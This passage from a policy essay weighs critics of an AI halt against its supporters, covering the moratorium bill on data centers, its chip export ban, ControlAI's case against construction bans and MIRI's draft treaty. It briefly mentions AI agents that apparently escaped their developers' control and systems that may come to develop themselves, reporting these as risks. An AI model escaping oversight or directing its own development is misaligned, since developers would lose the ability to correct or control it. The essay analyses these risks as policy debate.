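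The incident weakens Maréchal's objection less. She complained that people who warn about superintelligence blame the machine and excuse its makers. Whoever built the agents, gave them tools and ran the test is responsible for what happened at Hugging Face. But developers can be responsible for a system and still lose control of it. Liability gives them a reason to build carefully, but it can't compensate anyone for a disaster that leaves no survivors.

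The reply also depends on how certain the critic is. Someone who puts the chance of superintelligence within twenty years at 5 percent can't say that global surveillance is unnecessary. She would have to argue that its harms outweigh the risk, and so weigh one against the other as supporters of a halt do.

Some critics on the left can't use Bender's reply because they accept the danger. Links' *The silent bomb*, in a socialist journal, cites AI systems that have already escaped control and warns that they may come to develop themselves. It blames private ownership and competition between companies and great powers, and predicts that any safeguards companies adopt will be mostly for show. The charge of inconsistency is strongest against this position, because if competition causes the danger, public ownership of the companies in one country would still leave its government competing with all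 the others. To end the competition, countries would need an agreement and some way to check that others were keeping it.

### Courts, agencies and intelligence services

Critics can also answer that courts and labor or privacy agencies differ in kind from intelligence services. A court hears both sides, gives reasons and allows appeals. A labor agency usually acts on a complaint, and the employer knows about the investigation. An intelligence service works in secret, often on people who never learn of it and so can't object. On this view, critics accept that some institution must be able to see and stop violations, but they care how it operates.

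Regulation and security enforcement do differ, but an agency's name is a poor guide to which one it is doing. The Commerce Department, a civilian agency, shut down Anthropic's models in June 2026 with a secret letter. Civilian records also reach other agencies. In April 2025 the US tax service agreed to give immigration officials some taxpayers' addresses. Police in many towns bought license-plate cameras to fight crime. According to Common Dreams, the Electronic Frontier Foundation examined search logs from more than 3,900 agencies and found that officers had used the cameras in connection with protests and immigration raids. The reply therefore depends on independent courts and effective limits on sharing data between agencies. The United States has the courts but has not always enforced such limits.

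Maréchal's account of Washington raises another problem for her side. If the technology industry has taken over the federal government, it also controls any federal privacy or labor agency, and stronger regulation would give it another tool. Critics can answer by spreading enforcement among states, unions and private lawsuits, so that taking over one institution wouldn't defeat it. That makes sense for wages and discrimination but would work badly for a worldwide limit on training, since a state attorney general can't inspect a data center in Abu Dhabi.

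Much of the difference between a court and a spy agency is procedural, and a treaty could adopt some court procedures, for example by requiring inspectors to get warrants. Critics who rely on the contrast between courts and intelligence services would then have less to object to in the inspections, but open procedures would do little to find a hidden site.

### Local refusal and the export ban

The campaigners against data centers have the strongest claim to be practicing ordinary politics. A town council that refuses a building permit after a public hearing follows the normal rules and claims no emergency. It also needs no inspectors, because nobody can secretly build something that requires a planning permit, a water supply and as much electricity as 100,000 households. Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders, AOC Introduce Bill to Pause Data Center Growth* (2026) describes cities using zoning and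 counties using water and environmental codes. The charge of securitization does not apply when a town uses these powers to protect its own water and electricity bills.

Blocking a data center locally won't stop AGI, because the company can build in the next county. A national moratorium would prevent that, but companies could still build abroad. To address this, the sponsors' bill would have the Commerce Department ban exports of chips and computers for AI data centers, or for otherwise training or running AI at scale, to any country without laws "comparable" to those the bill requires in the United States. Bernie Sanders's office says this would stop a global race to build "an AI that destroys the planet".

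A country would avoid the export ban only if its laws required the government to approve AI products before release, share the wealth they create and protect workers from losing their jobs to AI. The laws would also have to let communities reject data centers, deny data centers subsidies and require them to create union jobs. Probably no country has all of these laws, so Kenya, India and France would all lose access at once. The United States wouldn't have them either when the ban took effect. Under the Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which critics called unfair to poorer countries, India and Kenya could each still have bought 50,000 H100-equivalents.

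The bill would treat France and Kenya alike and would stop American construction too, so it isn't a plan for American dominance. But the United States would keep the data centers it has, while most of Africa would be left with almost none. Residents of Nairobi would have no vote on this, although the sponsors insist that American communities should be able to approve or reject a data center. A campaign about local democracy would therefore use the same tool as a halt justified on security grounds, run by the agency behind the June order.

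The campaigners could drop the export ban and still get everything they say they want, since stopping Kenya from buying chips does not protect water in Indiana. Only a group that also wants to stop the AI race needs the ban, and Food & Water Watch's page asks Congress to pass the whole bill. Whether a group is inconsistent therefore depends on why it wants the moratorium. The charge applies to a group that wants to end the pursuit of AGI worldwide, supports the export ban and objects to chip controls when others propose them, but not to a group that wants the moratorium to protect its river.

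### ControlAI's case against banning data centers

Supporters of a halt don't all support the moratorium. ControlAI's *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?*, by Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour, rejects a ban on new data centers in the United States alone. They distinguish superintelligence from its precursors, the chips, techniques and existing AI systems that someone could use to build it. They think every country should ban superintelligence even if no other does, since an uncontrollable system would first threaten the government of the country that built it. But precursors also serve medicine, the economy and the military, so they argue that a country that gave them up alone would weaken itself and have to trust its rivals to follow.

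They also argue that a construction ban wouldn't work, because companies could move abroad, use the data centers they already have or improve their algorithms. They cite an estimate that training a model like GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019 and costs about $73 now. That is a fall of about 2.5-fold a year, partly due to cheaper chips. So a freeze would slow developers but not stop them, and it is hard to say how long the delay would last. The argument is sound against people who see the moratorium as a ban on AGI, but it doesn't address the majority of the campaign, who want it for the sake of their electricity bills.

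The distinction creates a civil-liberties problem that Leahy and Alfour don't discuss. A government can check compliance with a construction ban by observing sites from the road. To enforce a ban on superintelligence while allowing its precursors, it has to know what each laboratory is building and judge when a permitted system is about to become a forbidden one. That requires access to models, code and researchers. The moratorium is a less targeted economic restriction, but it needs much less domestic surveillance.

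Leahy and Alfour also want countries to monitor precursors together, under agreements that take effect only once enough countries have joined. This would remove their objection about one country disarming alone, and much of the difference between ControlAI's position and a limit on data centers. The possible penalties they list include export controls on countries that build data centers above a certain level, and sanctions or embargoes on those that automate too much of their economy. A Global South government that hoped to grow its economy by automating would therefore face limits on much more than superintelligence.

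Leahy and Alfour's complaints about AI companies would also worry digital-rights groups, which have defended open models. They say companies have harmed American security by, among other things, releasing open-source software and publishing research. They note that companies don't require security clearances, and they list researchers who left to start firms in Israel and France. A civil-liberties lawyer would say people are free to publish papers and change jobs.

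### The same test for supporters of a halt

Many supporters of a halt, including MIRI's researchers, fear concentrated power. Leahy and Alfour quote an AI company's chief executive who names AI companies as a possible threat to governments. Halt advocates want nobody to hold that much power, yet MIRI's draft treaty would give Washington and Beijing control over chips, inspections and permission to train AI. Critics can therefore accuse these advocates of concentrating power too.

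Supporters of a halt could reply, as the ethics critics do, that their rules cover only companies and large machines. That is true of a cap like Aguirre's, but not of MIRI's proposal, which includes a 16-chip limit and interviews with researchers.

They can also argue that superintelligence is near and that one defector would be fatal. That would justify worldwide enforcement but not a two-member council, since the fifteen-member council in the other version of the treaty could run the same inspections.

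A third defense is that governments are fundamentally different from companies because voters and courts can restrain governments. This is partly true of the United States and hardly true of China, where no court can overrule the Communist Party's leaders. Citizens of other nations can't vote in either country.

Their best reply, which the ethics critics don't need, is that the power to forbid something is less dangerous than the power to use it. A chief executive with an obedient superintelligence could do almost anything, but two officials who can only veto training runs can't use that veto to make anyone a dictator. Each government would also watch the other for cheating. This argument holds while the two remain rivals and neither secretly builds a superintelligence. It is weaker where the draft gives them more than a veto, as it does with remote off switches and strikes on countries that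 refuse to comply.

Halt advocates have the same problem with consent as the sponsors of the moratorium bill. Even if an American legislature openly debated and ratified the treaty, a country that never signed it would still face the export controls. Adding seats to the council and creating a court that individuals could use would reduce the problem without keeping inspectors from learning what they need. The main reason to leave these out is that the United States or China might refuse to sign a treaty that included them, and halt advocates who fear concentrated power should at least have to show that this risk is real.
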